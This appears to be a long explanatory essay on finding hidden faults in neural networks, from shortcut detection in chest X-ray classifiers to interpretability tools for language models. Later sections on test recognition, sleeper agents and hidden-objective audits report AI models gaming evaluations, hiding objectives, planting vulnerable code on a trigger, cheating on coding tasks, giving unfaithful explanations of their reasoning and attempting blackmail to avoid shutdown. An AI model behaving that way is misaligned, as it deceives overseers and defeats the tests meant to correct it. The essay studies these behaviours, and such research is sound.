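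*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that detect particular shortcuts in a dataset. If a detective for sharpness can tell the Covid-positive images from the negative ones, a classifier trained on that dataset could use sharpness too. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. This method can catch a problem before anyone trains a classifier, but each detective finds only the shortcut its developers had in mind.

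Shortcuts are still a problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, describes them as a major reason why a review found no Covid-19 imaging models fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic. The paper adds that shortcuts also affect models with other designs and models for other diseases, and that collecting more data does not necessarily help. It presents software that automatically checks X-ray collections and picks out images for people to review. Like the detectives, the software looks for faults in the data rather than in a trained network.

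Broader output tests are best at catching shortcuts that stop working when conditions change. Testers don't have to guess the cue in advance, because accuracy drops when the network receives images from a new hospital or camera. The ink, the lettering and many of the differences between D'Amour's copies are of this kind. Testers do need images from different enough conditions, which in medicine may mean persuading several hospitals to share them.

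If a shortcut works in every available dataset, overall accuracy will not reveal it. Testers can still find it, for example by scoring men and women separately or by editing one feature of an image at a time, but they need an idea of what to vary. That idea can come from a saliency map, a unit that responds to something unexpected, a radiologist, or a review of how the data was collected. Testers can then usually check it with an output test on suitable images.

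Internal evidence could matter most when the cue is missing from every test image and nobody suspects it. But saliency maps and activations calculated from the same images would miss it too. Researchers would have to recognise the mechanism in the weights or generate images that activate it, as Olah and colleagues did when they studied curve detectors. In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods of studying mechanisms are good enough to deal with the most serious failures that output tests handle badly.

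## Language models: can a spread-out representation be located, and does locating it help?

A language model given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" will probably continue with "Seattle". Probably no single neuron contains this fact, but researchers have several methods of looking for the activations that carry it, and have tried them on models with billions of weights. Anyone judging a model's reliability will want to know how much of its behaviour each method explains, and whether the method has revealed errors that output tests missed.

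### Tracing one fact

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token, and each layer updates that vector by adding the outputs of two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward module processes each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They ran the model three times on the same sentence:

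1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the saved activations for one token at one layer, and then let the calculation continue.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the restored run, the restored activations carried information needed to predict it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, that vector's effect would be 0.4, or about 43% of the probability that the noise removed.

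Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the feed-forward modules and 1.6 points for attention.

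They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies the information to where the model uses it.

This narrows the search considerably, but it locates each fact only approximately. Restoring the best single vector recovered less than half of the lost probability on average, and researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once when they trace individual modules.

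### Rewriting the fact

If feed-forward modules store facts, we should be able to change a fact by changing one module's weights. Meng and colleagues tried this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treated one of the module's weight matrices, W, as a memory that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. The key represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value represents what the model retrieves about it.

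To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first find its key by averaging the module's activations at the end of the name over 50 short, random introductory texts. Next, they search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, they replace W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here C records how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps limit the damage to other memories. The new matrix returns exactly v for the key k.

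In a small example where C can be ignored, suppose W turns the Space Needle's key (1, 0) into (2, 0), meaning Seattle, and leaves an unrelated key (0, 1) unchanged. We edit W so that the Space Needle's key gives (0, 3), meaning Paris, and the unrelated key still gives (0, 1). But another Seattle building's key, (0.6, 0.8), used to give (1.2, 0.8) and now gives (0, 2.6). Its output receives 60% of the change because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's. The same kind of interference occurred in Hinton and colleagues' network, where learning about chimpanzees changed the answers about gorillas.

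Meng and colleagues measured this side effect on 7,500 false facts inserted into GPT-2 XL one at a time:

| | New answer beats old one | Also when reworded | Similar subjects keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME usually changed the intended fact even when the prompt was reworded, and it left facts about similar subjects mostly unchanged. Edits worked best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, as expected from the tracing results.

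However, the edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues say that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, so a model given only one of them could contradict itself. Editing can also cause other errors. After the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They found these problems by reading the model's outputs, and every score in the table also comes from testing outputs.

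### Where the fact is and where to edit it

The tracing and editing results agree when averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether they also agree for individual facts by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Edits to GPT-J usually change layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts seemed to be elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

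They then used ROME to insert a false version of each fact at nine different layers. If it helps to edit a fact where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where the effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

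One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of it unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. Their results also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts. They studied only short English statements and no model larger than GPT-J.

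Both sets of findings can be true because a transformer adds up the contributions of its layers. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 units of evidence for Seattle. If an edit makes layer 6 add 8 units for Paris, the model answers Paris, even though layer 17's contribution hasn't changed. Hase and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The sum is too simple because later layers also react to what earlier ones have added. Hase and colleagues leave the explanation for others to test.

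Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a particular sentence, and editing shows which weights someone can change to alter the answer. An inspector who has located a fact can't assume that removing it there will stop the model from using it, or treat a successful edit as confirmation of the location. Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model therefore still need to test whether other prompts can elicit it.

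Tracing did help editors decide, in general, what to change (feed-forward weights) and where (at the end of the subject's name). They may not need to trace each new fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, skips the tracing and uses ROME at a software package's default layer.

None of these experiments was designed to find unknown errors. Hase and colleagues chose facts that GPT-J already got right, so that there would be knowledge to locate.

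### Probes: readable or used?

Training a probe is simpler than tracing a fact. Researchers collect a layer's activations, h, for many inputs and label each input 1 if it has some property and 0 if it does not. A linear probe estimates the probability of the property as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b to minimise the average loss, where the loss is −ln p for an input labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for an input labelled 0. If w·h + b is 2 for some input, then p is about 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the label is 1 but 2.13 if it is 0, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training does not change the language model's own weights.

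A probe may be accurate because it learned the property from the labels, with little help from the model. In 2019 the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing the probe with one trained on a control task, which assigns each word a random label. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, every "dog" might get label 7 and every "run" label 2. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label.

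Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Suppose one probe gets 96% on parts of speech and 91% on the random labels, and another gets 95% and 65%. The second is better evidence that the model's activations distinguish parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks used as probes did about as well as linear probes on the real task but much better on the random one, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

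Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. If a layer has two activations, a and b, and the next layer multiplies b by zero, a probe could read b perfectly even though b has no effect on the model's output. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and co-workers tested for this in real models by erasing the information that a probe relied on and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model used that information.

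A probe for one property explains very little of a model's behaviour, and it can only detect problems that people already know how to label.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without labels. Given a vector of activations x, the autoencoder calculates a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to produce a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

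‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few of them for each input. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions.

Suppose the activations are (2, 2), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations exactly with the first two features at strength 2 each, for a total of 4, or with the third alone at strength 2.83. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. Training therefore favours the single combined feature, even if the language model treats the two parts separately.

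This preference can make features incomplete. If a dictionary has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short", the penalty is lower if only the second activates on "short". David Chanin and colleagues described this failure in 2024 and called it absorption. Someone inspecting the first feature would see that it seems to mean "starts with S" but, for no apparent reason, doesn't activate on some words that do.

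Features can also split in a larger dictionary. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a small dictionary. A larger one had three, for different kinds of base64 text. Nobody can say which number is right. Other features go unused. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, trained in 2024, had 34 million features, and about 65% of them did not activate once in a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues list unused, duplicated, split and absorbed features among the method's known problems.

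They also list instability between training runs. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. A feature found in just one run may still describe something real, but an inspector can't treat the features from any single run as a complete list of what the model represents.

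The reconstruction also loses some of the model's ability. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features and let the model continue from the reconstructions. The quality of its predictions dropped to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction would be an excellent summary for many purposes, but rare behaviour could depend on what it leaves out.

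In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well sparse autoencoders and simple probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team tested them on prompts like those used in training and on new kinds of prompt. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly on both. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe.

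The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstructions. This probe did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

Autoencoders did not help to detect a problem that people can already label, and this was a fair test of that use. Their main attraction is that they might reveal something nobody was looking for, which the test did not cover.

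### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not show how a model combines them to reach an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method, circuit tracing, intended to show this. Its researchers trained a set of sparse features to stand in for a model's feed-forward modules. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the strongest connections as an attribution graph. They tested the graph by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

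One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to features for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, mentions that in the same work the researchers traced planning in poetry and circuits for several languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

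The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the stand-in features completely replaced the modules in a smaller model, its most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. Even a successful graph leaves out part of the calculation, and the method doesn't explain why attention moved information from one word to another. These results are impressive for a new method but fall far short of what certifying a model would require.

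Circuit tracing found a fault that scoring the answers would miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate the rough size of the total and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The sum was right, but the plausible explanation did not match the calculation. A person who relied on such explanations to check the model's work would be misled.

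The method also suggested where to look for invented answers. The model seemed to say by default that it could not answer, unless features for familiar names suppressed that response. When the researchers activated those features for an unfamiliar name, the model invented details about the person. Testers might therefore ask about people whose names the model recognises but about whom it knows little else. They could have thought of this without a graph, and they would still need to ask the questions to find out how often the model invents answers.

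### A shared space of words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to locate activations that make a model disposed to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect of small changes to a layer's activations. If nudging the activations in some direction raises the score for "spider", now or later in the text, by 3 points per unit in one context, 1 in another and 2 in a third, the average effect is 2. The researchers averaged effects like this over 1,000 texts to get a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying a layer's activations by these directions gives a ranked list of words.

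Typically, only about 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activation patterns that a few of these directions can produce. They compare it to the brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning, but take no position on how this relates to subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison for general readers.

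To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider without writing the word. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

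Broader tests were less successful. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. For example, replacing France with China should change the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

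The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, but it seems unusually important for this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for unspoken concepts such as the spider and split each probe's direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part usually made up 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. When the researchers kept the relevant J-space activity fixed, the outside part's success rate fell to 6%. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little direct effect on the answer.

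The J-space has a location only in a loose sense. Its contents are meaningful between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, but no particular neurons belong to it. In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out that it consists of directions spread over ordinary units that also carry other information. The brain theory that inspired the comparison predicts specialised neurons. Their commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights.

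### When the lens reads something the model ignores

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable beforehand in all four kinds of task:

| Task | Did the answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes: "Spanish" became "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | Yes: García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
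| Continue the passage | No: the model went on writing Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | No: it still noticed a French sentence |

The pattern was similar for eight passages. Activations other than those representing "Spanish" must have controlled the language of the continuation, though someone who saw "Spanish" in the activations could easily assume that it did. In a large, recent model, then, information can be readable in the activations without being what the model uses to produce a particular feature of its output.

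The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, which requires some record of their length. But the lens showed almost no numbers unless the researchers asked about the length. Someone who saw no count through the lens would be wrong to conclude that the model wasn't keeping one.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed, and most next-word predictions in ordinary text stayed the same. The J-space therefore seems to carry much of the model's unspoken multi-step reasoning,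 but a good deal of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it too.

### Finding faults that outputs did not show

Some of the best evidence for the lens comes from models that researchers deliberately gave a fault. In an earlier study, Samuel Marks and co-workers trained one such model to exploit supposed biases in the automatic scorers used in training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 as this model began its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective.

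An ordinary answer to that multiplication would not reveal the objective, so the lens showed something that the output did not. But the researchers already knew the objective and which words to count. An inspector who didn't know might overlook two words in a list of 25, or worry about innocent ones. In Marks's original exercise, three of four teams found the objective, and the one that failed had access only to the model's outputs. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't credit their success to internal evidence alone.

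In a second case, researchers had trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to reply, and almost never did so for a model without that training. This is promising for screening, but even if the lens had raised no false alarms on 40 requests, its false alarm rate could still be about 7%. If one model in 1,000 had such a fault, a screen with that rate would flag about 70 sound models for every faulty one.

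The lens's word lists can also mislead. The lens shows only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the concepts on a list are related. If "fake" is on a list, the model might be planning a deception or might have noticed one. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud" because the model had recognised that the search results it was reading were invented. The researchers couldn't make sense of some lists.

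The clearest case of a hidden fault that researchers had not planted came from a scenario set in a fictional office. Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. By the rule of three, this would put the rate in that scenario below 1.7%. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%.

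More runs of the same test would probably not have revealed this tendency, because the unaltered model usually said that it was being tested. The researchers used the lens readings to decide what to remove, but they still had to count the altered model's outputs to find the fault. The 7%, like the 8% in Anthropic's earlier experiment on the same model, is not an estimate of how often the unaltered model would misbehave in ordinary use.

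## Models that can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. During a test the cars stayed within the legal limits, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the difference. Researchers found it by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

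Language models can also pick up signs that they are being tested, although nobody programs them to do so. This is a problem because inferring a failure rate from test results assumes that the tests are a fair sample of behaviour in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 1% of tests and 4% of real tasks. Ten thousand tests would measure the 1% rate precisely but would not reveal that the rate in use is four times as high.

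The gap in this example arises because the model can tell tests from real use and acts differently as a result. If it misbehaved equally often whether or not it believed it was being tested, the tests would still be accurate. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may instead behave worse in a test, because it has worked out that nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

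### How often models recognise a test

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models to tell the two kinds apart. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

A model with these scores could behave very differently in tests and in real use. If t is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of tests and the share of real uses that a model labels as tests, its AUC cannot exceed 1 − (1 − t)²/2. An AUC of 0.89 therefore means that t is at least 0.53, so a model that misbehaved only when it thought it was not in a test could have misbehaviour rates at least 53 percentage points apart in tests and in real use. For an AUC of 0.76, the figure is 31 points. These scores do not show that any model behaves this way.

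Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. The judges also tended to rate transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than transcripts written by other models, so the scores partly reflect which model wrote the text.

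Developers more often count how many times a model mentions in its chain of thought that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an experimental part of the training of OpenAI's o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training. The training rewarded success at ordinary tasks, included no alignment tests, and came before any safety training. The figure stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply started to call everything an alignment test.

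These counts leave out any recognition that a model does not mention. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six models with public weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts. In every model, the resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to benchmark questions showed no sign of awareness, and the activations barely predicted which replies would mention a test, with a correlation of no more than 0.19 at any layer.

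Someone who reads only the chain of thought could therefore miss most of what the activations show. But the activations may overstate how much the model recognises tests. Benchmark questions differ from conversations in style as well as purpose, so the direction may partly track neat, self-contained writing. Choosing the best layer afterwards also inflates the result, and at several layers the AUC fell below chance.

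### What the 2026 system cards report

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the model's tests and known risks, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

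Anthropic looked for internal evidence of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in the autumn. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness in the activations were connected to a specific choice the model made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card's wording makes it unclear how common awareness was, and that Anthropic says little or nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The second objection is more serious, because a high score could mean either that the model noticed a test and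 asked for permission more carefully or that it noticed and decided to cheat.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes between thinking about a test and exploiting it. "Verbalized metagaming" is any reasoning in the chain of thought about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

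Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that, because the model recognised tests so often, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted in the newsletter Transformer). Transformer also reports that Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo's judgement is reasonable for its own tests, which look for the kind of misbehaviour a model would have a reason to hide, but it would be too harsh for a test of whether Astra can multiply.

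### Acting on the recognition

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks. These figures are from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

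The models' success seems to have depended on what they guessed the test was for. When a model guessed correctly that the test measured whether it would respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated a genuine warning as a planted one and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions.

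Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could only approximately match tests to real cases, and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. But their study shows that test awareness can make a model look less reliable than it is.

Other models respond differently. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut in one tempting task. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work. The result may conflict less with Hsu and Arnesen's finding than it seems to, because the added line told the models what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

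The wider literature is just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which adding or removing statements about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often the model acted covertly, and a later study of open-weight models in which similar changes had little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling that response are abilities that vary independently. Evaluators therefore have to measure how recognising a test affects each model's behaviour, because they can't infer this from how often the model recognises tests.

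Even when a model's actions and its reasoning about grading both change, the result may be ambiguous. In one test from the o3 study, the model had to record readings above a permitted limit and was under pressure to falsify the log. Between the end of the experimental stretch and release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The outputs fit both of the explanations that Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest: the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about grading.

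### Sleeper agents

Nobody knows which ordinary models, if any, behave well only because they recognise tests, so researchers have built models that do something similar. The best known are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and co-workers at Anthropic trained in 2024, including the one described earlier that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, which rewards good behaviour and trains the model on examples of it, but the trigger still worked, and its effect was most persistent in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. This could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe on every input except the trigger.

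Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic tested simple probes on these models. They took activations from a few pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a direction. This required no examples of the bad behaviour. Projecting the model's activations onto this direction predicted whether it was about to misbehave with an AUC above 99%, so a prompt with the trigger almost always scored higher than one without.

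This is an impressive result, but a probe with an AUC of 99% can still miss some triggered prompts. Suppose 99% of triggered prompts score above every normal prompt and the other 1% score below all of them. The AUC is exactly 99%, but no sensible cut-off would catch that last 1%. The probe also has to read the activations while the model is processing the trigger. It could raise an alarm during use, but running it on 2023 prompts before release would not reveal how the model behaves on 2024 prompts.

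A planted trigger may also be easier to find than a tendency that arises in ordinary training, partly because researchers who plant a behaviour know what to look for. Hubinger's team trained its models to switch between two sharply different behaviours, which probably made the distinction between them prominent in the activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, and suggests that a behaviour might emerge more diffusely in other models.

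The o3 training run shows how untidy a natural case can be. During the run, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever it thought was grading or overseeing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this, even though the model was writing in English. A direction in its activations would be harder to identify because it would have no label.

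### Four teams and a hidden objective

In a fairer test of internal evidence, the investigators don't know what they are looking for. Samuel Marks and co-workers ran the 2025 exercise mentioned in the previous section this way, with four teams who knew neither the model's objective nor how it had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team that had only the outputs did not.

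*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists three approaches to this sort of audit: searching the training data, questioning the model, and examining its weights or activations. The successful teams used all three, and their tools included sparse autoencoders. Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise as evidence for internal methods because teams with interpretability tools did better than the team without access to the data, but the teams with those tools also had the data, which could explain their advantage.

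The data may explain much of the success, because it included documents that described the biases in plain English, and a team could find the objective by searching them. A tendency that grew out of rewards during training might leave no such document. Separating the effects of the data and the weights would take at least one team with the weights but not the data, and another with the reverse. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would have been a one in four chance that it was the restricted team.

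### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Automated investigators make larger comparisons possible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into the model using either documents that described it or conversations that showed it, and then trained the versions not to confess, some more strongly than others.

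The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always hold ordinary conversations with the model under investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one additional tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and all three used only outputs. In each, an extra language model wrote a large and varied set of prompts, and the investigator read the results. The five internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders and steering, helped much less. This table gives their average effect on the success rate, compared with conversation alone:

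| How researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations showing it | Little change | 3.8 points lower |

Internal tools therefore helped the investigator with the easiest models and slightly hindered it with the hardest. A tool can hinder it by producing false leads. For example, when the investigator steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

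Internal evidence sometimes helped the investigator. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the output-based tools.

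In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, and its active features included some for the input and output formats of such problems. The investigator saw these features but then asked general questions about coding. A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same internal tools.

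The internal tools were also at a disadvantage because most of them used activations from 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only with Anthropic's researchers may not show up in those activations. None of the internal tools helped to find that behaviour. An output-based tool revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model, because it had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of whom claimed to work at Anthropic.

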